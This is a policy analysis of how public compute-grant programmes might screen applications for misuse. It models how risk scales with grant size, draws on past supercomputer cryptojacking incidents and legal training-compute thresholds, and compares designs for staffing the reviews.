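Suppose a small grant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misuse that would do C$10 million of damage. A reviewer would stop half of such cases, and one in ten of the people stopped would have no other source of compute. Reviewing the grant then prevents C$50 of expected harm. Suppose a grant 100 times larger has the same chances of misuse and of being stopped, but misuse would do C$100 million of damage and half of the people stopped would have no other source. Reviewing that grant prevents C$2,500 of expected harm. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but each factor could plausibly change with grant size.

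Larger projects could have a higher or lower chance of misuse. If each of n users has a small independent chance u of misusing the machine, the project's chance is 1 − (1 − u)^n, or about nu, so a project with forty users has about twenty times the risk of one with two. But programmes usually know the leaders of large projects better, which could lower the chance.

Estimates of harm from misuse should count only the harm that the compute adds. For cyberattack scenarios such as phishing and ransomware against small firms, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk from attackers who make no significant use of AI, and then the extra risk when they use it fully. By the same logic, a phishing campaign that someone could run from a laptop shouldn't count towards the risk of a grant.

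Except in consortia, reviewers may be more likely to stop misuse in a large project because its proposal is longer. Refusing an award achieves little if the applicant can still run jobs on spare capacity.

The last factor almost certainly rises with grant size. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a refused applicant could rent 2,000 GPU-hours for $4,000, but a million would cost $2 million. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applies a similar test to AI models that anyone can download, asking how much risk a release adds beyond what people could already do.

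### When multiplying the factors goes wrong

US homeland security officials have used a similar product, threat × vulnerability × consequence, to set priorities for protection against terrorism. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the three elements as a way to think about risk but rejected multiplying them to calculate terrorism risk. The factors aren't independent, and a choice that changes one also affects the others. Cox's *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) also warned that such formulas can misdirect protective effort.

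Multiplying the average harm of a misuse by the average chance of stopping it can overstate how much harm review prevents. Suppose nine misuses of compute grants in ten are careless and do 1 unit of harm each, while the tenth is deliberate and does 100. Reviewers stop 90% of the careless cases but only 10% of the deliberate ones, because those applicants lie. The average harm is 10.9 units and the average chance of stopping a case is 82%, so multiplying the averages gives 8.9 units of harm prevented per misuse, when the true figure is 1.8. A programme should therefore multiply each kind of misuse's share of cases by its harm and the chance of stopping it, then add the results.

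A cut-off can change how much applicants request. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recounts that when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers began to split theirs into smaller ones. If dishonest applicants likewise request less compute once a programme reviews its top tier, the link between grant size and risk that justified the cut-off will weaken.

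### The size-risk exponent

Suppose the chance of misuse grows as grant size to the power a, and the harm from misuse grows as grant size to the power b. Expected harm then grows as grant size to the power β = a + b, where β is the size-risk exponent. At β = 0, every grant has the same expected harm. At β = 0.5, a grant 100 times larger has 10 times the expected harm. At β = 1, expected harm is proportional to grant size. In the ten-grant example, the two largest grants account for 20% of the total expected harm at β = 0, 47% at β = 0.5, and 75% at β = 1.

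Risk coverage measures the harm that lies in reviewed grants, whether or not review can prevent it, so it uses only the first two factors. Calculating the top tier's share of preventable harm requires adding the exponents of the other two factors to β. In the C$50 and C$2,500 example, a grant 100 times larger has 10 times the expected harm, so β is 0.5. Its preventable harm is 50 times larger, which gives an exponent of 0.85.

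A power law can hold only over a limited range here, because three of the four factors are probabilities and can't exceed 1. An applicant's chance of having no alternative can rise from 0.1 to 0.5 over a hundredfold increase in size, but after that it can at most double.

### Deriving the coverage formula

The formula for the compute coverage of log-normal grants, Φ(σ − z), comes from weighting each grant by its size. If the logarithms of the sizes have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the largest fraction p of grants are those whose log size exceeds μ + zσ.

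We can find where the risk lies by weighting each grant by its size to the power β instead. At log size y, the bell curve has the exponent −(y − μ)²/2σ², and the weighting adds βy to it. Completing the square gives −(y − μ − βσ²)²/2σ² plus a constant, so the weighted curve is another bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved up by βσ². *Size bias for one and all* (2013) proves this result for any real β.

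The cut-off hasn't moved, so it is now only z − βσ standard deviations above the centre. The share of the risk above it is

Φ(βσ − z),

which is the earlier formula with βσ in place of σ. Physicists use the same calculation for airborne particles. *Dry deposition model for a microscale aerosol dispersion solver* (2016) gives it for particles above a chosen diameter, weighted by any power of that diameter.

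The table uses σ = 2.1, which is within the range of values that fit XSEDE's awards.

| β | Expected harm from a grant 100 times larger | Risk covered by largest 1% | Risk covered by largest 5% | Risk covered by largest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10% | 28% | 41% |
| 1 | 100 times | 41% | 68% | 79% |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 79% | 93% | 97% |

The top tier covers half the risk when β = z/σ. This happens at β = 0.78 for the largest 5% of grants and at β = 1.11 for the largest 1%. A reviewer who reads only the largest 1% and expects to cover most of the risk is therefore assuming that expected harm rises faster than compute.

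Uncertainty about β matters far more than uncertainty about σ. At β = 1, the largest 5% of grants would cover 62% of the risk if σ were 1.95, the lowest of the XSEDE fits, and 70% if it were 2.17, the highest. Changing β from 0.5 to 1 raises their share from 28% to 68%. Adding the exponent for replaceability to β = 0.5 gives a combined exponent of 0.85, at which the largest 5% account for 56% of the preventable harm, twice their 28% share of the total harm.

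Under the formula, the top tier covers a smaller share of the risk when grants are similar in size. INCITE's five largest Frontier awards account for 18% of the computing time, which implies a σ of about 0.32. Those five awards, 11% of the list, would cover 22% of the risk even at β = 1.5.

### Checking the formula against XSEDE's awards

At β = 1, risk coverage equals compute coverage, and the formula reduces to the log-normal Lorenz curve listed in *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019). The formula gives the largest 5% of XSEDE's allocations 68% of the compute and the largest 1% of allocations 41%. The actual shares are 69% and 36%.

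The log-normal formula's error for the very largest awards grows with β, because a higher β gives more weight to those awards, which were smaller on XSEDE than a log-normal predicts. Simakov and colleagues report the mean and variance of award sizes in each group. The average squared size is the variance plus the square of the mean, so the risk shares at β = 2 can be calculated without a fitted curve. By this calculation, the largest 1% of allocations would carry 81% of the risk, compared with 97% under the log-normal formula.

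The same means and variances also limit how much of the risk the largest grants can carry when β = 1.5. The largest 1% would carry between 59% and 66% of the risk, well below the table's 79%. The largest 5% would carry between 88% and 92%, close to the formula's 93%. The table is therefore reliable for a top tier of about 5%, but when β is high it overstates how much risk a review of only the top 1% would cover.

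### When misuse needs a minimum amount of compute

Harm may not rise smoothly with grant size. Suppose a certain misuse requires a minimum amount of compute, m, and every grant above m carries the same expected harm.

If m is above the cut-off, reviewing the top tier covers all of the risk. If m is below it, the grants between m and the cut-off are not reviewed, and coverage is the number of grants above the cut-off divided by the number above m. For example, reviewing XSEDE's 662 largest allocations covers 19% of the risk if m equals the size of the 3,525th largest (662 out of 3,525), and 5% if even the smallest allocation is enough for the misuse.

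The largest 662 allocations hold 69% of the compute in all of these cases, so that share does not show how much of the risk they cover. Another programme with as many grants above m and as many above the cut-off would have the same risk coverage, even if its grants were nearly equal in size.

If expected harm also grows with size above m, coverage becomes

Φ(βσ − z) / Φ(βσ − z_m),

where z_m is the point on the bell curve that corresponds to m. With m at the 3,525th allocation, the largest 662 would cover 41% of the risk at β = 0.5 and 73% at β = 1, so a low m matters less when β is high.

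The minimum grant size, m, depends on the misuse. Suppose half the expected harm comes from training a dangerous model from scratch, for which m is above the cut-off, and half from adapting an existing model, which any grant allows. If the second kind of harm doesn't rise with grant size, reviewing the largest 5% of grants covers all of the first half and 5% of the second, or 52.5% of the total.

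The minimum also changes over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of more efficient training. Under the access effect, a given level of performance takes less compute, so m falls for a known misuse and more people can reach it. Under the performance effect, everyone gets better performance from the same compute, so the largest users still reach new capabilities first. If m starts at ten times the cut-off and halves every year, it falls below the cut-off after a little over three years, and review of the top tier no longer covers all of that misuse. By then, a new danger may have appeared that only the largest grants make possible.

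A cut-off in hours has an advantage over the legal thresholds for training compute because it also counts inference, the running of a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it surveys attaches a duty to inference. A cut-off in hours still misses the compute, possibly enormous, that somebody else used to train a model the project brings in.

### Does scale bring danger within the range of public grants?

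People who favour reviewing the top tier start from the link between compute and capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, and that outsiders can measure it early and verify it. It calls compute an imperfect proxy that is suited to deciding which models deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) is more cautious because compute is a less direct measure of risk than capability is, but it also considers compute useful because it is easy to measure. Both papers give some support to using compute in a misuse review, which only has to decide which requests deserve a closer look.

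Egan and Heim make the most detailed case for checking only the largest users. They wanted US cloud companies to verify customers who use about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Such a threshold would catch a handful of projects, all run by companies that could afford the paperwork. They argue that a threshold low enough to catch every AI model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise proposes limiting identity checks to users above a threshold, and would have providers deny that level of compute to anyone they hadn't verified.

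This is hard to apply to public grants because they are much smaller than frontier training runs. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4. By the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's own valuation, all the GPU time it awarded in 2025 was worth about C$16 million, so their threshold would almost certainly have caught none of its projects. Even if danger rises steeply near the frontier, a Canadian project with 500 RGU-years may be no more dangerous than one with 50.

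Egan and Heim also concede that some less advanced models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons without massive compute, and they leave those models to other safeguards. Critics go further, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker's view that “the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing”. The two sides disagree about the value of β across the grant sizes that public programmes award.

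### Could a refused applicant rent the compute?

The other argument for reviewing the top tier is that large grants are harder to replace, which can hold even if every grant carries the same expected harm (β = 0). Refusing a dangerous project a million GPU-hours could end it, but the leader of a project refused a few thousand would just rent them from a cloud company. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that US providers had no duty to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI compute.

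One reply is that renting leaves records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how providers already collect customer information for billing, and how the US Department of Commerce proposed identity checks for foreign customers in early 2024. A public grant costs nothing and gives its holder a respectable reason to use the machine. Someone who has no money, or who doesn't want to leave a payment record, may find even a small grant hard to replace, while a government-backed group might be able to replace a very large one. This dispute is about the fourth factor, which depends as much on the applicant's money and wish for secrecy as on the size of the grant.

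### Do many small chances add up to more?

One reason to look at small grants is that there are so many of them. XSEDE made 12,564 allocations outside its largest 5%. If every allocation had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of misuse, the chance of at least one misuse would be about 70% among the smaller allocations and about 6% among the largest 662. For the two groups to carry equal risk, a misuse in the top tier would have to do 19 times as much harm on average as one among the smaller allocations.

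Defenders of reviewing only the top tier can answer that this is quite possible. The average allocation in the top tier was 42 times the size of the average one below it, so harm would not have to rise as fast as compute. Many small grants also go unused and so cannot be misused. Leaving out XSEDE's unused allocations reduces the ratio from 19 to about 12. The two sides still disagree about β, now split into the chance of misuse and the harm it would cause. One side expects the chance of misuse to be about the same for every grant, while the other expects the harm to rise fast enough to make up for the smaller number of large grants.

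### Can one severe misuse outweigh the rest?

A rare disaster can account for most of the expected harm from small grants. If one small grant in a million leads to C$100 billion of damage, that possibility alone adds C$100,000 to the expected harm of the average small grant. Ordinary misuse that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and does C$10,000 of damage adds only C$10. A review that covers 95% of the compute could then miss nearly all of the risk.

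This argument needs a low m because it assumes that a small grant is enough for the disaster. Someone who thinks that only large-scale training could cause such harm will put m above the cut-off, and reviewing the top tier then covers the risk. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that many harmful campaigns are feasible on consumer hardware. That would support a low m, but it would also mean that reviewing small grants prevents very little, because a person who is refused one can carry on at home.

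Small grants are most worth reviewing when they provide enough compute for serious harm and more than the applicant could easily get elsewhere. How many grants meet both conditions depends on m and on who is applying. Canada's minimum GPU request, about 18,000 hours on H100 chips, would cost $36,000 at the assumed rental price. An organised criminal group could probably pay that, so refusing it the grant might only delay the work. A student acting alone might not be able to get the compute without the grant.

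## Evidence on where misuse occurs and how much compute it needs

Nobody has measured β, the rate at which expected harm grows with grant size, or m, the minimum compute needed for misuse. The relevant evidence consists of a few known abuses of research machines and a larger literature on how much compute dangerous AI work requires.

### Known abuses of research machines

The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2014) describes the clearest public case of a researcher abusing his own access. He mined bitcoin on NSF-funded supercomputers at two US universities, using more than $150,000 worth of computing to make bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. He claimed to be running tests, but neither university had authorised any, and he may have tried to hide what he was doing. He lost access to all NSF-funded supercomputers, and NSF suspended him government-wide.

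The inspector general didn't report the size of his award, so we can't tell whether a cut-off would have flagged him. At an assumed five cents per core-hour, the $150,000 of computing he stole is 3 million core-hours, six times the median XRAC research award at XSEDE. A running total of use might have caught him even if his award was small. Reviewing his proposal probably wouldn't have, since few applicants would mention bitcoin.

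In the other known cases, the attackers were outsiders. In May 2020, they broke into at least a dozen supercomputers in Germany, the UK, Switzerland and Spain, according to SiliconANGLE's *Supercomputers in Europe hacked to run cryptocurrency mining software* (2020). The first one hit was apparently ARCHER, the predecessor of ARCHER2. INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, says the attackers used logins stolen from academics and mined the cryptocurrency Monero. The evidence that mining took place at every site is thin. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* notes that none of the centres disclosed technical details and that the published malware samples came from only two incidents.

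Three more cases became public in 2026. South Africa's Lengau supercomputer went offline after a break-in at the end of May. Early statements, reported in The Citizen's *Cybersecurity breach forces SA's supercomputer offline* (2026), mentioned compromised logins but not mining. A minister's written reply to Parliament, covered in ITWeb's *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed*, later established that the intruders had installed mining software.

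Tom's Hardware's *Japan’s most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* reports that in November, intruders reached servers holding the personal data of more than 4,000 users of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. TechRadar's *Japanese supercomputer hit by suspected cyberattack* reports that the operator shut the machine down when someone tried to log in with a compromised credential. Neither article reports any theft of computing time.

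The third case came to court the same month, but the alleged break-ins are much older. Cybernews' *Canadian hackers accused of hijacking university computers to mine cryptocurrency* reports that a US grand jury has indicted two Canadians on charges of breaking into universities with supercomputers between 2016 and 2019. No court has yet tested the charges.

Screening by award size would not have caught any of these break-ins. The intruders used other people's accounts or a security flaw in the system, so the legitimate users' proposals could have been honest. Projects with many users may well be more exposed because they have more logins to steal, but reading their proposals more closely would not protect those logins.

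Unexplained load is a better clue. Lengau's users noticed poor performance before the shutdown, and ITWeb reports that the repairs include better monitoring for abnormal workloads. At Clemson University in South Carolina, staff became suspicious because the Palmetto supercomputer was running at full capacity with no students or researchers using it, according to AVNetwork's *How Clemson keeps cryptominers off its supercomputer*.

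Because a programme loses only the hours that mining uses, β is 1 if every award is equally likely to be hit and the thief can use all the hours in the one he gets into. If he runs on spare capacity, the size of the award hardly matters and β is close to 0. Mining also doesn't require a public machine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* describes the alleged theft of more than $3.5 million of computing from two commercial cloud companies. The man later received a year in prison, according to Hindustan Times' *Crypto-miners are quietly colonising computers*.

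Six episodes in about twelve years are too few to estimate reliably how often misuse happens, and none of them involved a harmful AI model. Operators have reasons not to disclose misuse, and the Canadian case took some seven years to reach court. Mining is also easy to notice because it keeps processors busy, while someone who adapts a model within an approved award leaves no such sign.

The absence of known AI cases is therefore weak evidence that there have been none. If 1 in 10,000 of XSEDE's 13,226 allocations had involved serious misuse, and each case had a one in five chance of becoming public, the expected number of public cases would be about 0.26, and the chance of seeing none would be 77%.

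### The case that danger rises with compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the fullest argument that a model's risk rises with its training compute. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, and lower loss tends to go with greater capability. A more capable model can do more damage when misused, and its failures do more harm because more people rely on it.

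Experiments on scaling laws give good evidence of a regular relationship between training compute and loss. Loss is a less reliable guide to what a model can do, because models get worse at a few tasks as they grow and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. The harm a capable model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can respond.

The overall correlation in a chain like this is lower than the correlation at any single link. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8 cubed, or about 0.51. Grant size adds a fourth link, because many large grants are used to simulate oceans or turbulence rather than to train models. If that link also had a correlation of 0.8, the overall correlation would fall to about 0.41. Part of the argument also applies poorly to misuse,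 because few people rely on a model that someone trains in secret.

Heim and Koessler's argument about evasion is stronger. A developer can adjust a model to score lower on a particular test, but cutting training compute to stay below a threshold makes the model weaker. Likewise, someone who wants to train a dangerous model from scratch will get a worse one if they request a tenth of the hours to avoid review. This protection disappears if the person can pool several grants or start from a finished model.

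They also propose that cruder measures of risk should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. By that standard, a large request could justify extra questions, but its size alone would not justify a refusal.

### Legal thresholds in GPU-hours

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10^26, but set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

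These figures can be compared with compute grants by converting them into GPU-hours. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. At 40% of that peak, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. Reaching 10^25 operations takes about 7 million GPU-hours, or 800 H100s running for a year.

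Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost $7 million, assuming $1.80 per H100-hour. At 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak, the cost would be about $12.6 million. Their estimate allows for only 3.9 million GPU-hours, so they must have assumed either that the chips run much closer to their peak or that they use faster, less precise arithmetic.

The table applies the 40% assumption to several grants. It treats each GPU on Frontier and Aurora as an A100, which has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second.

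| Amount of compute | Operations | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's minimum GPU request | 2.6 × 10^22 | 18,000 |
| Former US threshold for biological models | 10^23 | 70,000 |
| Largest Frontier award in the 2026 list | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.8 million |
| AuroraGPT's award on Aurora, 2026 | 8 × 10^24 | 5.7 million |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 7 million |
| All GPU time awarded in Canada, 2025 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 9.8 million |
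| SB 53 threshold | 10^26 | 70 million |

AuroraGPT's award comes close to the EU threshold and might exceed it, because Aurora's chips are nominally faster than an A100. The largest Frontier award reaches a quarter of that threshold. These figures are upper limits, since a real project also uses hours for tests, failed runs and running the finished model. No grant in the table comes near California's threshold.

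If the worst misuses need as much compute as these laws imply, hardly any public grant is large enough for them. Reviewing the largest grants would then cover all of that risk, but there would be very little of it. Such a review would matter much only if less compute were enough for dangerous misuse.

### Danger well below the legal thresholds

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that none of the policies justified the number it chose. The legal thresholds are therefore poor evidence of where m lies. She also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, so nobody could set a threshold with confidence.

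Her best-known evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. But comparing parameters exaggerates the saving in training compute, because Llama has about 22 times fewer parameters but took only about five times less compute to train. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama's used about 15 trillion, which works out to roughly 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama.

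Running the finished model, however, takes about 22 times less compute, because the compute needed for each token rises with the number of parameters. A holder of a small grant gains more from this than from the reduction in training compute, because training would still take 7 × 10^23 operations, or about 500,000 H100-hours.

However, Hooker also reports that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to memorise more of their training data, which can leak private information. Both effects appear far below 10^25 operations, so some harms do grow with compute within the range of public grants. These harms are mostly accidental, though, and it is unclear whether deliberate misuse follows the same pattern.

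Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges the purpose of thresholds, which is to select models for a closer look. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate AI systems well, and that merely requiring large models to be registered has almost no downside. Asking the largest applicants a few questions about misuse would similarly take little effort. Because this argument rests on the low effort of asking rather than the size of the grant, it also supports a light check on small grants.

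### How much compute biological models take

Biological models are the most important test of the size-based view because they can be dangerous while being much smaller than the leading language models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from 2023, used 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the 10^23 threshold. That much compute would take about 420,000 H100-hours, or around 330,000 node-hours on Frontier if each GPU is counted as an A100. At least 31 of the 46 awards in the 2026 list are larger than that.

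Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, is larger, with 40 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion tokens, which by the same rule gives 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 1.6 million H100-hours. That is just within the largest Frontier award. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov describe rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and a marked slowdown afterwards, so such models may not grow much further in the near future.

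For large, general-purpose biological models, m is probably between 10^23 and a few times 10^24 operations. In Canada, 10^23 operations is about 98 RGU-years, at least several times the typical award. Reviewing the largest grants would catch most attempts to train such a model if the cut-off was no higher than 98 RGU-years.

The largest biological models aren't necessarily the ones to worry about. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models at specific tasks, and that the large models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations. Someone with a specific harmful aim might therefore do better with a small specialised tool. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which favours governing AI through compute, likewise lists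 among the limits of that approach specialised models that have dangerous capabilities but need little compute.

It is hard to say how low m could be for a specialised tool. Epoch AI has compute estimates for only 163 of the 361 models in its biology dataset. If developers are less likely to publish compute figures for small models, the known figures overstate how much compute biological models typically use.

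### Starting from a finished model

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a grant holder can skip the original training. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, 1% is 70,000 H100-hours, but a single fine-tuning run can be far smaller. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion more tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or about 300 H100-hours, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Canada's minimum GPU request would cover sixty such runs.

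The same grant could run a much bigger model. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 1,000 GB of memory, so it would need at least thirteen 80 GB H100s, and in practice perhaps sixteen. The 18,000 GPU-hours would be enough to run sixteen H100s for nearly seven weeks.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. A reviewer could not tell this from the number of compute hours in the grant used for the improvements.

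This evidence doesn't show that a small grant alone is enough for serious harm. The user may still need scarce data and expertise, and anyone planning a biological attack would need a laboratory. But for people who have those things, a small grant provides enough compute, and a review cut-off based on compute hours would miss them.

### How soon a capability fits into a smaller grant

As training gets more efficient, a given capability takes fewer operations to train. If that number falls by a factor of f each year, a capability that takes m operations now will be trainable with a grant of g operations after ln(m/g) / ln(f) years.

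The compute needed for a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would have to fall by a factor of about 390 to fit into Canada's minimum GPU request. That would take 5.4 years if the requirement fell threefold each year, and 2.6 years if it fell tenfold. To fit into an average Frontier award, the requirement would have to fall by a factor of about eight, which would take less than two years at the slower rate.

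How fast compute requirements fall is uncertain. Llama-3 8B appeared about seven months after Falcon 180B and took a fifth of the compute, equivalent to roughly a fifteenfold fall over a year. But Hooker chose that pair because it is striking, so the usual rate is probably lower. Heim and Koessler expect the link between a fixed threshold and a given level of risk to weaken gradually. Even if requirements fell only threefold a year, a cut-off fixed in GPU-hours would need revisiting every year or two.

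### Two replies about small grants

Someone who accepts that m is low can still doubt that reviewing small grants would help, partly because other safeguards exist. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, whatever computer the design came from. Heim and Koessler argue that most AI regulation, including criminal law, should apply regardless of training compute. These safeguards work best against harms that require a visible step, such as ordering DNA, and less well against software attacks, which can go directly from the computer to the victim.

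The other reason is that a refused applicant can rent the compute. At $1.80 per H100-hour, a price that Heim and Koessler call optimistic, the 300-hour fine-tuning run would cost $540. The amount of computing a dollar buys also doubles every 2.1 years. If the compute needed for a fixed capability fell threefold a year as well, the price of that capability would fall about fourfold a year.

Renting enough compute to train a model the size of xTrimoPGLM-100B would still cost about $760,000, which few individuals could pay. A public grant therefore makes the most difference when it provides roughly 70,000 to 1.6 million H100-hours, the range for training a large biological model.

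### What values of β and m fit the evidence

The evidence is consistent with quite different values of β for different kinds of misuse. The ranges in the table are judgements, because nobody has the data to estimate them.

| Misuse | Least compute (m), in H100-hours | Plausible β above m |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing machine time | Almost none | 0 to 1 |
| Running or adapting an open-weight model | Up to a few hundred | 0 to 0.5 |
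| Training a large biological model | 70,000 to 1.6 million | 0 to 1 |
| Training a model above the EU threshold | 7 million | Unknown |

For open-weight models, β could be above 0 because more hours let someone make more attempts or run the model for more people. But it is probably well below 1, since most of the danger comes from the model itself, which somebody else paid to train. For large biological models, β does not affect coverage as long as the cut-off is below m.

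A single β for a whole programme is therefore a rough average over its mix of users, most likely between 0 and 1. Across that range, the largest 5% of XSEDE-like grants would account for 5% to 68% of the risk. A programme could narrow the range by finding out how many of its projects use open-weight models and how many train biological models. Few application forms include these questions.

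## Setting the cut-off and checking the grants below it

If β could be anywhere between 0 and 1, a programme can't work out the right cut-off from its list of awards. It has to compare the cost of reviewing a particular grant with the harm the review would prevent.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth doing if the expected harm it prevents outweighs its burdens, including staff time, the applicant's time and any delay to honest research. The expected harm prevented is the product of the four factors described earlier, from the chance of misuse to the chance that the applicant can't get the compute elsewhere.

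Suppose reviewing a grant of size x₀ prevents harm h, and the harm prevented grows as grant size to the power γ. A review that costs c then breaks even at a grant size of

x₀ × (c/h)^(1/γ).

In the earlier invented example, a review prevented C$50 of harm for a small grant and C$2,500 for one 100 times larger, which gives a γ of 0.85. If the small grant is 1,000 GPU-hours and a review takes 40 hours of staff time at C$100 an hour, the cut-off should be about 170,000 GPU-hours. If a review takes 10 hours, the cut-off falls to about 34,000.

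The same rule applies to a light check. Suppose the check takes an hour of staff time and stops a fifth of the harm that an intensive review would stop. On the same figures, it is worth running only on grants above about 15,000 GPU-hours. But if automation cuts the staff time to six minutes, it is worth running on every grant of 1,000 GPU-hours or more. Light checks also raise the cut-off for intensive review by about 30%, because they have already removed a fifth of the harm that the review would have prevented.

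When γ is low, the cut-off is very sensitive to the other figures. At γ = 0.25, cutting the cost of a review to a quarter lowers the cut-off by a factor of 256. At γ = 0 there is no cut-off, because a review is worth its cost either for every grant or for none.

The calculation depends only on the smallest grant still worth reviewing, not on the programme's total compute or the share held by its largest projects. A programme that reviews enough grants to cover a fixed share of its compute can therefore set the wrong cut-off. In the ten-grant example, covering 75% of the compute means reviewing the grants of 600,000 and 150,000 hours. If an eleventh project arrives with 1.5 million hours, the programme can reach 75% by reviewing that one and the grant of 600,000. It would then stop reviewing the grant of 150,000 hours, even though that grant is as dangerous as before.

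Concentration determines how many grants lie above the cut-off, and so how many hours the reviews take in total. The medians that Simakov and colleagues report for XSEDE give two examples. A cut-off of 5.2 million SUs would have selected about 60 allocations a year, or 2,400 hours of work at 40 hours each. A cut-off of 640,000 SUs would have selected about 320, or 12,800 hours. A programme that can't spare 12,800 hours a year may have to set a higher cut-off, but it should recognise that it is leaving worthwhile reviews undone.

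### Staffing a programme of 2,400 grants

This example assumes a programme that makes 2,400 grants a year, close to XSEDE's rate. XSEDE counted each machine separately, so this figure is on the high side for a programme that counts requests. ACCESS received 1,167 requests in its first year.

We assume that an intensive review takes 40 hours. Merit review of a large request probably takes 10 to 30 hours, and the extra time allows for an interview and a specialist's opinion. We also assume that a light check takes one hour and that a full-time reviewer works 1,600 hours a year.

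Intensive review of the largest 5% of grants, or 120 grants, takes 4,800 hours, the work of three full-time reviewers. Light checks on the other 2,280 take 2,280 hours, or about one and a half more people. Intensive review of all 2,400 would take 96,000 hours, or 60 people, which is more than any programme is likely to pay for.

### Four designs compared

The table compares four ways of using reviewers' time. The top tier's coverage comes from the log-normal formula with σ = 2.1. A light check counts as a fifth of an intensive review.

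| Design | Hours a year | Risk coverage at β = 0 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier only | 4,800 | 5% | 28% | 68% |
| Top tier plus light checks on the rest | 7,080 | 24% | 42% | 74% |
| Top tier plus 100 random audits of the rest | 8,800 | 9% | 31% | 69% |
| Review triggered by subject or user, at any size | 7,200 | 51% | 51% | 51% |

In the last design, every grant gets a light check, and the answers flag 5% of grants for intensive review. A grant might be flagged because the user plans to train a model on DNA sequences, or because the user's affiliation can't be confirmed. The 51% coverage figure assumes that a flagged grant carries 20 times the expected harm of an unflagged one of the same size, and that flags are equally common at every size. Under these assumptions, coverage doesn't depend on β.

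That factor of 20 is a guess, but it is possible to work out how good the trigger needs to be. If flagged grants carry r times the risk of others, the flagged 5% hold

0.05r / (0.05r + 0.95)

of the total. To match a review of the top tier alone, r has to be about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 40 at β = 1. A factor of 7 seems achievable, since most work on public machines has no obvious harmful use. A factor of 40 would be hard to reach with a short form.

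Lying also weakens the trigger. Suppose half of the expected harm comes from applicants who hide their real subject, so that the form flags them no more often than other applicants. Coverage then falls from 51% to about 28%, the same coverage as reviewing the top tier alone gives at β = 0.5.

An hour of light checks reaches 40 times as many grants as an hour of random audits, so light checks are a better use of time if each one is more than a fortieth as effective as an intensive review. They probably are against careless or ineligible users, but may not be against an eligible researcher with a plausible cover story.

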